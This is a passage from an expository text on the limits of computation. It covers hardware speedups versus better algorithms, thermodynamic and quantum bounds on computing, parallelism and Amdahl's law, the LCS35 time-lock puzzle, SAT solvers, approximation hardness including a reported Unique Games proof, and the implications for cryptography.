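|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n³ | 104,000 | 1.04 million | 10.4 million | 1.04 billion | 10.8 billion |
| 2^√n | 2,500 | 3,595 | 4,890 | 8,075 | 10,000 |
| 1.307ⁿ | 129 | 155 | 181 | 232 | 258 |
| 2ⁿ | 50 | 59 | 69 | 89 | 100 |
| 2^(2ⁿ) | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The last column is for a quantum computer that needs only the square root of the number of steps, as in Grover's search, and performs each step as fast as the original machine. Real designs are far slower per step, and not every algorithm allows this gain. Where it applies, the quantum computer can solve in B steps what would take the original machine B² steps, so the gain is the same as making the original machine B times faster, where B is about 10¹⁵ here. This squares the solvable size for n³, quadruples it for 2^√n and doubles it for 2ⁿ. For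 2^(2ⁿ), it adds exactly 1 before rounding.

Speed is more useful to someone who has one particular instance to solve. Exhaustive search over 100 variables takes the original machine 40 trillion years, while a machine 10¹² times faster takes 40 years. But the faster machine would still need 40 trillion years for 140 variables.

### Faster machines and better algorithms

Replacing exhaustive search with the 1.307ⁿ algorithm raises the solvable size from 50 variables to 129 on the same machine. Exhaustive search would need a machine 2⁷⁹ (about 6 × 10²³) times faster to reach 129 variables. The advantage grows with the size of the formula. At 100 variables, using the better algorithm is equivalent to having a machine 3 × 10¹⁸ times faster, and at 200 variables, about 9 × 10³⁶ times faster.

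A polynomial-time algorithm would help far more. At n = 1,000, an n³ algorithm takes a billion steps, or one second. The 1.307ⁿ algorithm takes about 10¹¹⁶ steps and exhaustive search about 10³⁰¹, so the machine would have to be about 10²⁹² times faster to finish exhaustive search in a second.

Faster hardware makes a good algorithm more valuable. Replacing a 2ⁿ-step algorithm with an n³-step one makes the largest solvable instance about 2,000 times larger on the original machine, and more than 10 million times larger on a machine 10¹² times faster. Speed can even make an impractical polynomial algorithm usable. An n¹⁰-step algorithm takes 10³⁰ steps at n = 1,000, which is 32 trillion years on the original machine but 32 years on the faster one.

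An algorithm with a better growth rate helps only on problems large enough for it to overtake the old one. The subexponential algorithms for 3-SAT overtake earlier methods only on formulas too large to write down, so on any real formula they help less than a slightly faster processor would. For problems with proved exponential lower bounds, such as generalised chess, no polynomial-time algorithm exists. A better algorithm may still reduce the exponent, but eventually extra speed can only add to the solvable size rather than multiply it.

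### The energy cost of erasing a bit

Physics limits how large s can be. In 1961 Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information has a minimum cost in energy. A bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 before erasure is certainly 0 afterwards, so the computer's disorder falls, and the disorder of its surroundings must rise to compensate. The surroundings receive heat of at least

kT ln 2 per erased bit,

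where T is the temperature in kelvins and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Data centres used an estimated 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures cited in *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* (Condon, Doty and colleagues, 2026). At Landauer's minimum energy for erasing a bit, that is enough for about 6 × 10³⁸ erasures at room temperature. A machine that erased one bit for each key it tried could search all the 128-bit keys with this energy, but searching all the 138-bit keys would take more than 570 times as much.

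Riedinger (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Quantum Search*, considers a more extreme case, in which an ordinary machine runs at 2.7 kelvins, the temperature of the faint microwave radiation that fills space, and uses all the light the Sun will emit over the next five billion years. Its chance of finding a 256-bit key would be about 3 in 100 billion.

These figures assume that the machine erases information, but it doesn't have to. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed how to convert any computation into a reversible one, in which every state has only one possible predecessor, so no step loses information. His original method records the whole history of the computation, which can take as much memory as the computation has steps. Later methods use less memory but more time. According to Condon and colleagues, it is still unknown whether every computation has a reversible version that increases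 neither time nor memory by more than a constant factor.

Even an erasure doesn't have to waste energy. Condon and colleagues give the example of a particle in a cylinder that represents 1 in the top half and 0 in the bottom half. A piston erases the bit by pushing the particle into the bottom half. If the piston moves slowly enough, letting it move slowly back later recovers all the work. Fast compression loses some of the work for good. Today's computers lose so much energy through this kind of fast, irreversible operation that Landauer's minimum is a tiny part of the energy they use. The minimum applies to machines that erase bits and let the heat escape, and reversible machines could in principle go below it.

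### The number of operations per joule

A different limit applies to reversible machines too. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that a quantum system with average energy E, measured from its lowest possible energy, takes at least

h/4E

to change into a state that a measurement can tell apart from the original with certainty. Here h is Planck's constant, 6.63 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds.

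The parts of a quantum state with different energies behave like turning arrows, and the arrows for higher energies turn faster. The state becomes completely distinguishable from the original only when the arrows' contributions to the overlap between the two states cancel. The fastest case is an equal superposition of energies 0 and 2E. After a time of h/4E, the arrow for 2E has turned half a circle while the arrow for 0 hasn't moved, so their contributions cancel.

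A system can swap between two states at this rate, but it can pass through a long sequence of different states only half as fast, at 2E/h states per second. One extra joule therefore adds at most about 3 × 10³³ operations per second. The machine has to contain this energy but, unlike the energy in Landauer's formula, doesn't have to turn it into heat.

*Ultimate physical limits to computation*, by Lloyd, applied the faster, two-state rate to an "ultimate laptop", a one-kilogram computer that uses all of its mass-energy, mc², for computing. It could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. In 13 days it could search all the assignments to 188 variables. In the same 13 days, an ordinary computer running an n³ algorithm could solve an instance of size 104,000.

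A real laptop is much slower because nearly all its energy is locked up in the mass of its particles and it uses billions of electrons to store one bit. According to *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025), quantum computers already reach the limit if you count only the energy of the interactions that carry out their gates. The paper proposes measuring a problem's difficulty by the smallest product of energy and time needed to solve it. Under this measure, getting the answer in half the time takes twice the energy.

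Margolus and Levitin's theorem limits how often a system can reach a completely different state, which isn't quite the same as how often it can perform a step. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) described quantum systems whose computing speed grows without limit relative to their energy as the computation gets longer. A firm limit on speed therefore needs further assumptions, such as a maximum density of information and a maximum signal speed. Both are physically reasonable, but the theorem doesn't include them.

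### A computing budget for the universe

Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, extended the calculation to all the matter that could have affected us since the Big Bang. He ignored small numerical factors:

1. In a universe of age t, light has had time to cross a distance of about ct, so the volume is about c³t³.
2. If matter has density ρ, the energy in that volume is about ρc² × c³t³.
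3. Dividing by ħ, which is h/2π, gives the maximum number of operations per second. Multiplying by t gives a total of ρc⁵t⁴/ħ.
4. The universe's density is close to 1/(Gt²), where G is the gravitational constant. The total then simplifies to (t/t_P)², where t_P is the Planck time, √(Għ/c⁵), or about 5.4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds.

For t of about 10¹⁰ years, the result is roughly 10¹²⁰ operations. Lloyd also estimated that the matter could store about 10⁹⁰ bits. By comparison, he estimated that all human-made computers had performed no more than 10³¹ operations in the previous two years.

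A computer made of all this matter could have tried every key of up to about 399 bits, at one operation per key, since log₂(10¹²⁰) is about 399. With Grover's algorithm, the limit would double to about 797 bits. For 3-SAT, 10¹²⁰ steps of the 1.307ⁿ algorithm would be enough to solve instances with about 1,030 variables in the worst case. A problem that takes 2^(2ⁿ) steps would be out of reach beyond n = 8.

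This limit covers only the past, and the universe may last much longer. In *Universal Limits on Computation*, Krauss and Starkman estimated how much computing is possible in the future if the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating. They imagined sending out machines at nearly the speed of light to turn matter into radiation and beam it home. The machines could harvest only an eighth of the volume that signals can currently reach. The expansion would also reduce the energy of the returning radiation to an eighth of its original value on average, so about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules would arrive.

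The accelerating expansion also produces faint radiation with a temperature of about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvins, and cooling a computer below that would take energy. At this temperature, Landauer's minimum is so small that the harvested energy could process 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits. By coincidence, this is again enough to search keys of about 399 bits. A reversible machine could do more with the same energy.

Grover's algorithm mostly escapes both Landauer's limit and Margolus and Levitin's. All its steps are reversible except setting up the qubits and reading them out. Its state also moves only gradually from the starting superposition to the marked place, so it may reach a completely distinguishable state only once, at the end. Riedinger derived a separate limit for a self-contained quantum machine, including its power supply and controls. To find an n-bit key with certainty, the machine needs work W and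 time t with

W × t ≥ ħ × √(2ⁿ − 1).

Riedinger also described a physical process that almost reaches this limit. Even a machine that turned all the matter within the cosmic horizon into energy and ran for 100 trillion years, until stars stop forming, couldn't be certain of finding a key longer than about 830 bits.

| Limit | Budget | Longest key | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lloyd, the past | 10¹²⁰ operations | 399 bits, or 797 with Grover's algorithm | All matter computes, and each operation produces a distinguishable state |
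| Krauss and Starkman, the future | 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits | 399 bits | The machine pays Landauer's cost, and the universe's expansion keeps accelerating |
| Riedinger, quantum search | 4.6 × 10⁶⁹ joules for 100 trillion years | About 830 bits | The machine is closed and can look up keys in superposition |

Doubling the length of a key is a common rule for protecting it against quantum search. The rule is reasonable for any machine that engineers know how to design, because real quantum computers are nowhere near the physical limits. At those limits, doubling isn't enough. A 65-megawatt data centre running ordinary computers at Landauer's minimum for five years has about a 1% chance of finding a 128-bit key. Riedinger calculates that a key would need 394 bits to be equally safe from an ideal quantum machine with the same power and time.

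All these figures are for exhaustive search, so they don't apply to an attack on a 2,048-bit RSA key with Shor's algorithm, which doesn't try keys one by one.

### Many copies or one faster thinker

Running a machine s times faster gives s times as many operations per second, and so does running s copies of it. Margolus and Levitin's limit applies equally to both. Lloyd points out that if a computer divides its energy evenly among N gates, each gate can run at most 1/N times as fast as a single gate with all the energy, so the maximum total is the same.

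With enough memory, a machine that is s times faster can imitate s copies of the original by giving each a turn, but the copies can't always imitate the faster machine. They can't match its speed when each step of a calculation needs the result of the one before. An exhaustive search can be divided among the copies, so for that task either option adds log₂ s to the number of variables that can be handled in the same time.

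Most jobs mix both kinds of work. Gene Amdahl's 1967 argument about such jobs is now called Amdahl's law. If a fraction f of the work has to happen in sequence and N processors can share the rest perfectly, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / (f + (1 − f)/N).

Suppose a job takes one processor 100 hours, 5 of which are sequential. With 1,000 processors, the other 95 hours shrink to under 6 minutes, but the 5 hours remain, so the job runs about 19.6 times as fast. Adding more processors can't make it run more than 20 times as fast.

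| Sequential share | 10 copies | 1,000 copies | 1 million copies | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 19.6 | 20.0 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 500 | 999 | 1,000 |

A processor that is 1,000 times faster finishes every job in the table in a thousandth of the time. If only 1% of a reasoner's work on a question is sequential, a million copies working in parallel take longer to answer it than a single reasoner that thinks 100 times faster.

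In 1988 John Gustafson objected that people with more processors usually take on larger jobs rather than repeat the old one. If 1,000 processors spend 5% of an hour on sequential work and the rest on parallel work, they do what would take one processor about 950 hours. This is consistent with Amdahl's law because sequential work is a much smaller share of the larger job. Copies help more with doing extra work in the same time than with finishing a given job sooner.

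### Problems that seem to need one step after another

Some tasks that look sequential can be done faster in parallel. Adding up a million numbers one at a time takes 999,999 steps. But if processors add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, they need only 20 rounds. The class NC contains the problems that a polynomial number of processors can solve in a number of rounds that grows as a fixed power of log n. Multiplying matrices and computing determinants are both in NC.

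Every problem in NC is also in P, since one processor can do the work of polynomially many in polynomial time. No one knows whether P contains any other problems. The best candidates are the P-complete problems. A problem in P is P-complete if every other problem in P can be translated into it in a way that is easy to run in parallel. If one P-complete problem were in NC, all of P would be. Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo describe in *Limits to Parallel Computation* (1995) how algorithm designers have failed to find highly parallel methods for any of them.

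The standard example is the circuit value problem, which is to work out the output of a circuit of "and", "or" and "not" gates, given its inputs. One processor can do this easily by going through the gates in order. Many processors can evaluate a whole layer of gates at once, but they have to finish each layer before starting the next, and nobody knows a general way to skip layers. The problem is P-complete because a circuit can represent any polynomial-time computation, with one or a few layers for each step.

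A small change to a problem can remove the difficulty. Suppose a program goes through the points of a network in a fixed order and selects each point that has no link to one it has already selected. Working out which points it selects is P-complete. But if the answer doesn't have to be the set this program selects, there are fast parallel methods for finding a set of unlinked points to which no other point can be added.

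The failure to find fast parallel methods for P-complete problems suggests that none exist but doesn't prove it, just as with the failure to find fast algorithms for NP-complete problems. P-completeness also doesn't rule out modest gains, such as finishing a hundred times sooner with a thousand processors. And a problem that is hard to parallelize can still be quick to solve. One processor can solve the circuit value problem in very little time, while exhaustive search for 3-SAT takes exponentially long but is easy to divide among any number of processors.

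Some calculations are provably sequential in the query model. One example is following a chain of entries through a huge random table, where each entry gives the next place to look. A processor has almost no chance of guessing an entry it hasn't read, so following t entries takes about t rounds of lookups, however many processors are used. Repeatedly applying a hash function is the practical version of this, although the proof doesn't cover shortcuts that exploit the function's code.

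The table must be too large to read. If it had only a million entries, a million processors could each find where two steps lead from one entry, then combine their results to find where four steps lead, then eight. After 20 rounds, they would know where more than a million steps lead from every entry. A 256-bit hash function has 2²⁵⁶ possible inputs, so no collection of processors could do this for all of them.

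### The time-lock puzzle LCS35

In *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996) looked for a way to "send information into the future" by encrypting a message so that nobody could read it until a computer had worked on it for a chosen length of time. Encrypting it with a short key wouldn't work, because N computers can search for the key N times faster than one. They needed a calculation that extra computers couldn't speed up, so they chose repeated squaring.

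The solver starts with 2 and squares it t times in a row, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a number n. The last remainder reveals the message. For n = 77 and t = 6, the remainders are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16.

The puzzle's creator has a shortcut because only the creator knows the two primes whose product is n, here 7 and 11. Starting from 2 and squaring t times gives 2 to the power 2ᵗ, and its remainder after division by n depends only on the remainder when 2ᵗ is divided by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. For t = 6, 2⁶ = 64 leaves a remainder of 4, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16. With a 2,048-bit n, the shortcut takes a few thousand multiplications even if t is in the trillions. Finding the shortcut without knowing the primes is as hard as factoring n.

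In 1999 Ron Rivest set a puzzle of this kind, called LCS35, to seal a time capsule at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for about 35 years. Rivest explains in *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions* how he chose t. A computer of the time could do about 3,000 squarings per second in the programming language Java. He assumed that speeds would rise by 22% a year until 2012 and by 7.5% a year after that, and set t at 79,685,186,856,218, or about 80 trillion. At the 1999 speed, the puzzle would have taken more than 840 years.

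Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught Belgian programmer, solved the LCS35 puzzle on 15 April 2019. He used one core of an ordinary desktop processor and a free arithmetic library that was much faster than the Java code. The calculation took three years and three months (Rivest, 2019, *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle*). *A Programmer Solved a 20-Year-Old, Forgotten Crypto Puzzle* reports that Fabrot told only close friends, because anyone with a faster processor could have started later and overtaken him.

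A group called Cryptophage nearly did. It ran a new squaring algorithm by Erdinç Öztürk on a programmable chip and finished on 10 May 2019, after only two months.

| | Squarings per second | Time for 80 trillion squarings |
|---|---|---|
| Java program, 1999 | 3,000 | More than 840 years |
| Rivest's forecast for 2019 | About 65,000 | 39 years |
| Fabrot's desktop computer | About 780,000 on average | 3 years and 3 months |
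| Cryptophage's chip | About 15 million on average | 2 months |

The solvers still had to do every squaring. MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT’s 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle* quotes Rivest as saying that the work needed for each one had been "reduced by much more than I predicted". The puzzle prevented people from dividing the chain of squarings among many computers, but not from doing each squaring faster. Part of that improvement came from parallel work within a squaring, since a chip can work on many digits at once. Rivest and colleagues had allowed for a little of this in 1996.

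Cryptophage's chip ran sequential steps about 5,000 times faster than the Java program had 20 years earlier, which cut the time for repeated squaring from centuries to months. The same speedup would let an exhaustive search handle only 12 more variables in a given amount of time.

Rivest set a new puzzle in 2019, with a 3,072-bit n and 2⁵⁶ squarings, about 900 times as many as before. He expects it to take 15 years, according to ScienceBlogs' *Ron Rivest publishes new time lock puzzle* (2019). Cryptophage's chip would need about 150 years at its 2019 speed, even if the longer numbers didn't slow it down. The squarings must therefore be at least ten times faster on average to finish within 15 years.

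A quantum computer could skip the squarings by factoring n with Shor's algorithm and then using the creator's shortcut. There could also be a shortcut for ordinary computers that nobody has found, since no one has proved that repeated squaring has to be sequential.

### Which speed helps, and where none does

| Kind of problem | One machine s times faster | s copies |
|---|---|---|
| Cost n^k, easy to share | Multiplies the size by s^(1/k) | The same |
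| A chain of t dependent steps | Multiplies the length of the chain by s | Little or no gain |
| Exhaustive search, 2ⁿ | Adds log₂ s to the size | The same |
| Cost 2^(2ⁿ) | Adds almost nothing | At most the same |
| Undecidable | Still no algorithm for every instance | Still no algorithm for every instance |

A faster machine can't solve an undecidable problem, because it runs the same programs as a slower one and only gets the same answers sooner. A program that gives a wrong answer or never answers on the slower machine will do the same on the faster one.

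In the Busy Beaver problem, a home computer can determine by simulation whether any five-state machine halts, but one six-state machine runs for more than 2↑↑↑5 steps before it halts. Lloyd's 10¹²⁰ operations for the whole observable universe are far too few to simulate that run, so by simulation alone, a computer using the entire universe would have the same five-state limit as a home computer.

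For the halting problem, only infinite speed would make a difference. Suppose a computer took one second for its first step, half a second for the next, a quarter for the one after that, and so on. It would complete infinitely many steps in two seconds, so it could run any program and see whether it had stopped by then. But under Margolus and Levitin's limit, each doubling of speed doubles the energy the computer needs. After 200 doublings, it would have to contain about 5 × 10²⁶ joules, more than the Sun gives off in a second, and it would still have infinitely many steps left.

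## How hard problems are handled in practice and where that fails

Programs routinely solve satisfiability formulas with a million variables, although no known algorithm can solve every thousand-variable formula in a practical amount of time. The limits on hard problems mostly concern the worst instances and exact answers. Instances from engineering usually have structure that a program can exploit, and a nearly optimal answer is often good enough. Cryptography is different because its designers try to generate instances with no structure an attacker can use.

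### How a SAT solver works

Chip makers look for design errors with programs called SAT solvers. They write a formula that has a satisfying assignment exactly when some input makes the chip misbehave. An assignment then reveals an error, and a proof that none exists rules that kind of error out. Most solvers repeat these steps:

1. Propagate. When all but one part of a clause is false, make the remaining part true. Repeat until nothing more follows.
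2. Branch. If no clause has failed, guess a value for another variable and return to step 1.
3. Learn. If a clause has failed, work out which guesses caused the conflict and add a clause that forbids that combination.
4. Go back to the earliest point at which the new clause forces a value, and return to step 1.

Suppose a formula includes the clauses (not a or not c or d), (not a or not c or e) and (not a or not d or not e). The solver guesses that a is true, then b, then c. Propagation makes d and e true, and the last clause fails. The conflict doesn't depend on b, so the solver adds the clause (not a or not c), undoes its guesses about b and c, and sets c to false. The new clause rules out a quarter of all assignments, however many other variables the formula has.

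João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah introduced this kind of learning in 1996. Solvers now handle formulas from chip design with millions of variables and clauses. In these formulas, guessing the values of a few variables often determines most of the others. Theorists can't fully explain why the method works so well.

Solvers have also settled mathematical questions. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used one to show that you can colour the whole numbers from 1 to 7,824 red and blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² are all the same colour, but that you can't do this for the numbers from 1 to 7,825. The solver ran on 800 processor cores, ruled out all 2⁷⁸²⁵ colourings in about two days, and produced a 200-terabyte proof.

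The same programs can fail on much smaller formulas. Random 3-SAT formulas with about 4.26 clauses per variable and no solution become too hard at several hundred variables. Solvers also struggle with a formula stating that n + 1 pigeons can each have their own hole when there are only n holes. A person can see that this is impossible by counting, but standard solvers derive every new clause by a rule called resolution. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution needs exponentially many steps to refute this formula. His theorem applies to resolution and not to every method, and a solver with rules for counting can refute the formula quickly.

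### The shortest tour of Sweden

On 18 March 2003, the Danish computer scientist Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden that was 855,597 map units long. His program improved a tour by repeatedly swapping a few of its links for others. A search like this has a usable tour at every step, but it can't show that no shorter one exists.

To show that, researchers calculated a lower bound on the length of every possible tour:

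1. Give each link a number from 0 to 1 instead of requiring the tour to use it or not.
2. Require the numbers on the links at each place to add up to 2, because a tour arrives once and leaves once.
3. Require the numbers on the links out of any group of places to add up to at least 2, so that the tour can't split into separate loops.
4. Find the numbers that give the smallest total length, using a method called linear programming. Every real tour obeys these rules, so none can be shorter than this total.
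5. Add more rules that every tour obeys, which raises the bound. When this stops helping, split the problem into one case that uses a particular link and another that doesn't.

By June 2003 the bound had reached 855,528, so Helsgaun's route was at most 69 units too long, or less than 0.01%. The bound matched the route on 20 May 2004, fourteen months after he found it. The full computation took the equivalent of about 85 years on one processor, according to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*

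A delivery company would have gained nothing from the extra fourteen months, because the route stayed the same. Anyone can check a route's length by adding up the lengths of its links, but there is no known type of short proof, available for every map, that no shorter route exists. Eurasia Review recommends that route-planning software report its lower bound on the length along with the route, so that users know how much they might still save.

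### Proteins, chess and Go

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. A natural way to formalise predicting that shape is to ask for the fold with the lowest energy. In 1998 Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that finding this fold is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, even in a simplified model with two kinds of bead on a cubic grid.

Biologists need the shapes of real proteins, which are far from the worst case. A protein that took a billion years to fold would be useless to a cell, so natural selection favours chains that fold easily. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on about 170,000 known structures and the sequences of related proteins. If two positions in a chain tend to change together as the protein evolves, they probably touch in the folded protein. In a blind test in 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 out of 100,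 close to the accuracy of laboratory methods. It is less reliable for proteins with few known relatives. It estimates how accurate its predictions are, but it doesn't prove that any fold has the lowest energy.

Game programs avoid a hard problem in a similar way. Generalised chess and generalised Go under Japanese rules provably take exponential time to solve, but a program can beat a person just by choosing better moves on the usual board. AlphaZero, also from DeepMind, learned to judge positions by playing against itself. In 2017 it beat Stockfish, a leading chess program, while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second. AlphaZero didn't determine whether White can force a win from the starting position.

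### When approximation is as hard as an exact answer

For some problems, finding even a roughly optimal answer is NP-hard. Checking whether a network of n points has a round trip that visits every point once can be turned into a shortest-tour problem by giving existing links a length of 1 and missing links a length of 1,000n. If the round trip exists, the shortest tour has length n. If it doesn't, every tour uses at least one missing link and is longer than 1,000n. An algorithm that always found a tour at most 1,000 times as long as the shortest one could distinguish these cases, and would therefore solve an NP-complete problem.

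This argument works only with unrealistic distances, where a missing link can be far longer than a detour around it. For points in the plane, Sanjeev Arora and Joseph Mitchell independently discovered polynomial-time algorithms in 1996 that find a tour within 1%, or any other fixed percentage, of the shortest length.

For 3-SAT, creating a similar gap between good and bad instances requires the PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem, which Arora and colleagues proved in 1992. The theorem gives a way to write certificates that a checker can test by reading only a few randomly chosen bits. Some certificate passes every possible check if the original formula is satisfiable, but otherwise every certificate fails at least half of the checks.

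This gives a new 3-SAT formula in which each bit of the certificate is a variable and each check becomes at most K clauses, where K is a constant. If the original formula is unsatisfiable, at least half of the checks fail whatever the certificate, and each failed check violates at least one clause, so every assignment violates at least 1 in 2K of the new clauses. An algorithm that could always tell a satisfiable formula from one with this many violated clauses would solve 3-SAT.

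The sharpest result of this kind is Håstad's theorem that it is NP-hard to guarantee to satisfy more than 7/8 of the clauses. When each clause has three different variables, an algorithm can guarantee 7/8 by setting the variables one at a time, each to the value that would satisfy more clauses on average if the remaining variables were set at random.

### The Unique Games theorem

Max-Cut is the problem of dividing a network's points into two groups with as many links as possible between them. In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson published an algorithm that guarantees about 87.8% of the maximum number of links. It gives each point an arrow of length 1 and makes the arrows of linked points as nearly opposite as it can, using a polynomial-time method called semidefinite programming. It then uses a random plane to split the arrows into two groups.

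Two arrows at an angle θ add (1 − cos θ)/2 to the total that the algorithm maximises, and the plane separates them with probability θ/180°. This probability is at least 0.878 times the pair's contribution at every angle. For five points linked in a ring, neighbouring arrows end up 144° apart and the total is about 4.52. No division can cut more links than this total, so none can cut all five, and the plane cuts four.

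NP-hardness proofs had ruled out only guarantees above 16/17, or about 94.1%, according to *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026). Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture of 2002 implied that 87.8% was the limit. A unique game is a set of equations such as x − y = 3, in wrap-around arithmetic. Each equation has two variables, and the value of one determines the other. If all the equations can hold at once, a solver can easily find a solution by guessing one variable and using the equations to work out the rest. This method breaks down if even 1% of the equations must fail, because the solver doesn't know which ones to ignore.

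Khot conjectured that it is NP-hard to tell games where nearly all the equations can hold at once from games where hardly any can. OpenAI released a proof on 6 October 2026. Xie (2026) states the result precisely in *What the Machine Invented*. For any ε and δ between 0 and ½, a polynomial-time reduction turns satisfiable 3-SAT formulas into games where at least a fraction 1 − ε of the equations can hold, and unsatisfiable ones into games where at most a fraction δ can. With ε and δ both at 1%, the task is to tell games where at least 99% of the equations can hold from games where at most 1% can. OpenAI's formal proof in Lean has 475 files and includes a proof of the PCP theorem from scratch.

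Reductions of this kind represent values as large tables and test them with random changes. The hard part was designing a test that valid tables almost always pass and invalid ones usually fail. In 2018 Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra finished proving a weaker result, in which about half of the equations can hold in the good case. OpenAI's proof reuses their main theorem but changes the random noise in the test so that it rarely affects valid tables. In a post quoted by Mowshowitz, Aaronson wrote that his wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards proving the conjecture for as long as he had known her.

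By the theorem, it is NP-hard to guarantee any fixed percentage higher than Goemans and Williamson's for Max-Cut. According to Quanta Magazine's *First Big Steps Toward Proving the Unique Games Conjecture* (2018), Prasad Raghavendra showed in 2008 that, if the conjecture held, semidefinite programming would give the best possible guarantees for all problems of satisfying as many constraints as possible. The theorem therefore means that, unless P equals NP, a cleverer reasoner can't find a polynomial-time algorithm with a better worst-case guarantee for any of these problems.

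Slower algorithms could still do better. A subexponential algorithm for unique games has been known since 2010, and Xie explains that it doesn't contradict the new theorem because the reduction makes instances enormously larger.

### Approximating the closest lattice point

The closest vector problem is to find the point in a given lattice that is nearest to a given target point. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced that approximating the answer is NP-hard even when the permitted error factor grows as N^(1/400), where N is the number of dimensions. Within days, *Hardness of Euclidean Closest Vector within n^(1/2−ε) and Binary Nearest Codeword* (Song, 2026) raised the exponent to any fixed value below ½.

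Song's proof first turns a 3-SAT formula into the problem of finding the codeword of an error-correcting code that differs from a given string in the fewest positions. If the formula is satisfiable, some codeword is close to the string. Otherwise, every codeword is much further away. The proof then turns the code into a lattice made up of all the whole-number points whose pattern of odd and even coordinates matches a codeword. Flipping d bits corresponds to moving a distance of √d, so a gap of nearly N for codes becomes a gap of nearly √N for lattices.

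Hardness proofs will probably stop near √N. *Mathematics and Efficiency of Song's CVP Hardness Reduction* (Gao, 2026) explains that at a factor of about 0.37√N or more, short certificates exist both for targets close to the lattice and for targets far from it. If the problem were NP-hard at that factor, every unsatisfiable formula would have a short proof of unsatisfiability, which most researchers doubt. Lattice cryptography relies on approximation factors above √N, so these hardness theorems don't show that its problems are NP-hard.

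The theorems also rely on lattices far larger than those used in practice. Gao made Song's reduction more efficient, but for an error factor of N^(1/4), the number of dimensions still grows roughly as n³², where n is the number of variables and clauses in the formula. Ignoring constant factors, a formula with n = 100 becomes a lattice with about 10⁶⁴ dimensions.

| Problem | What a polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee | What is NP-hard to guarantee |
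|---|---|---|
| Shortest tour of points in the plane | Within 1%, or any other fixed margin | The exact answer |
| Satisfiable Max-3-SAT | 7/8 of the clauses | Any larger fixed fraction |
| Max-Cut | About 87.8% of the best cut | Any larger fixed percentage |
| Closest codeword of length N | Within a factor of about N/log N | Within N^(1−ε) |
| Closest vector in N dimensions | Within a factor that grows almost exponentially | Within N^(1/2−ε) |

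### Why cryptography needs hardness on average

NP-hardness is not enough to make a code secure. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published an encryption system based on the NP-complete problem of finding numbers in a list that add up to a given total. They started with easy lists such as 2, 3, 7, 14, where each number is larger than the sum of those before it, and disguised them with secret multiplications. In 1982 Adi Shamir found a fast way to undo the disguise. The system's keys were easy instances of a problem that is still NP-complete in general.

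A secure system needs a fast way to generate random instances along with their answers, and almost all of these instances must be hard for anyone without the answer. Factoring a random number is often easy, since half of all whole numbers are even. RSA key generators therefore choose two large random primes and multiply them. Even if P and NP differ, such a procedure may not exist, because hard instances could be too rare to find or impossible to generate along with their answers.

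Some problems can't be hard on only a few instances. In the discrete logarithm problem, an attacker sees gˣ in wrap-around arithmetic and wants x. The attacker can multiply gˣ by gʳ for a random r to get a new instance whose answer, x + r, is equally likely to be any possible value. An algorithm that worked for only 1% of values would therefore solve any instance after about 100 tries on average.

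In 1996 Miklós Ajtai proved that solving random instances of a certain lattice problem would make it possible to approximate the shortest vector in every lattice, including the worst ones. This is the main theoretical argument for lattice cryptography, but it still assumes that the approximation problem is hard on the worst lattices. *Finding a Shortest Vector and More in 2^(n/2+o(n)) Time* (Hhan, September 2026) gives an algorithm that solves a closest vector problem on random lattices, but it still takes exponential time and memory.

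### Cryptography after quantum computers and AI

| System | Typical use | Against a large quantum computer |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | Encryption and signatures | Shor's algorithm breaks it |
| Elliptic curves | Agreeing on keys, and signatures | Shor's algorithm breaks them |
| AES with 256-bit keys | Encrypting data with a shared key | Should survive, since Grover's search still needs about 2¹²⁸ steps |
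| ML-KEM and ML-DSA, based on lattices | Replacing RSA and elliptic curves | Thought to survive |
| SLH-DSA, based on hash functions | Signatures | Thought to survive |
| McEliece, based on error-correcting codes | Encryption | Thought to survive |

The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis doesn't change any row. Factoring already had a subexponential algorithm, and RSA keys are long enough to allow for it. An attacker can write the search for an AES key as a satisfiability formula, but the new algorithms don't speed up the search for formulas of that size. Twyman reports in *Another AI Breakthrough* that OpenAI's science lead said the company had checked that the result doesn't break existing encryption.

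The refutation does matter in theory, because it rules out fully exponential security for any cipher whose circuit has a number of gates proportional to its key length. Recovering the key for such a cipher amounts to solving a 3-SAT formula whose number of variables is also proportional to the key length, and the new algorithms do that in subexponential time.

A proof that P equals NP would be more serious. Nicky Mouha, a former cryptographer at the US standards agency NIST, told Axios that it would make almost all cryptography breakable in theory, though not necessarily in practice.

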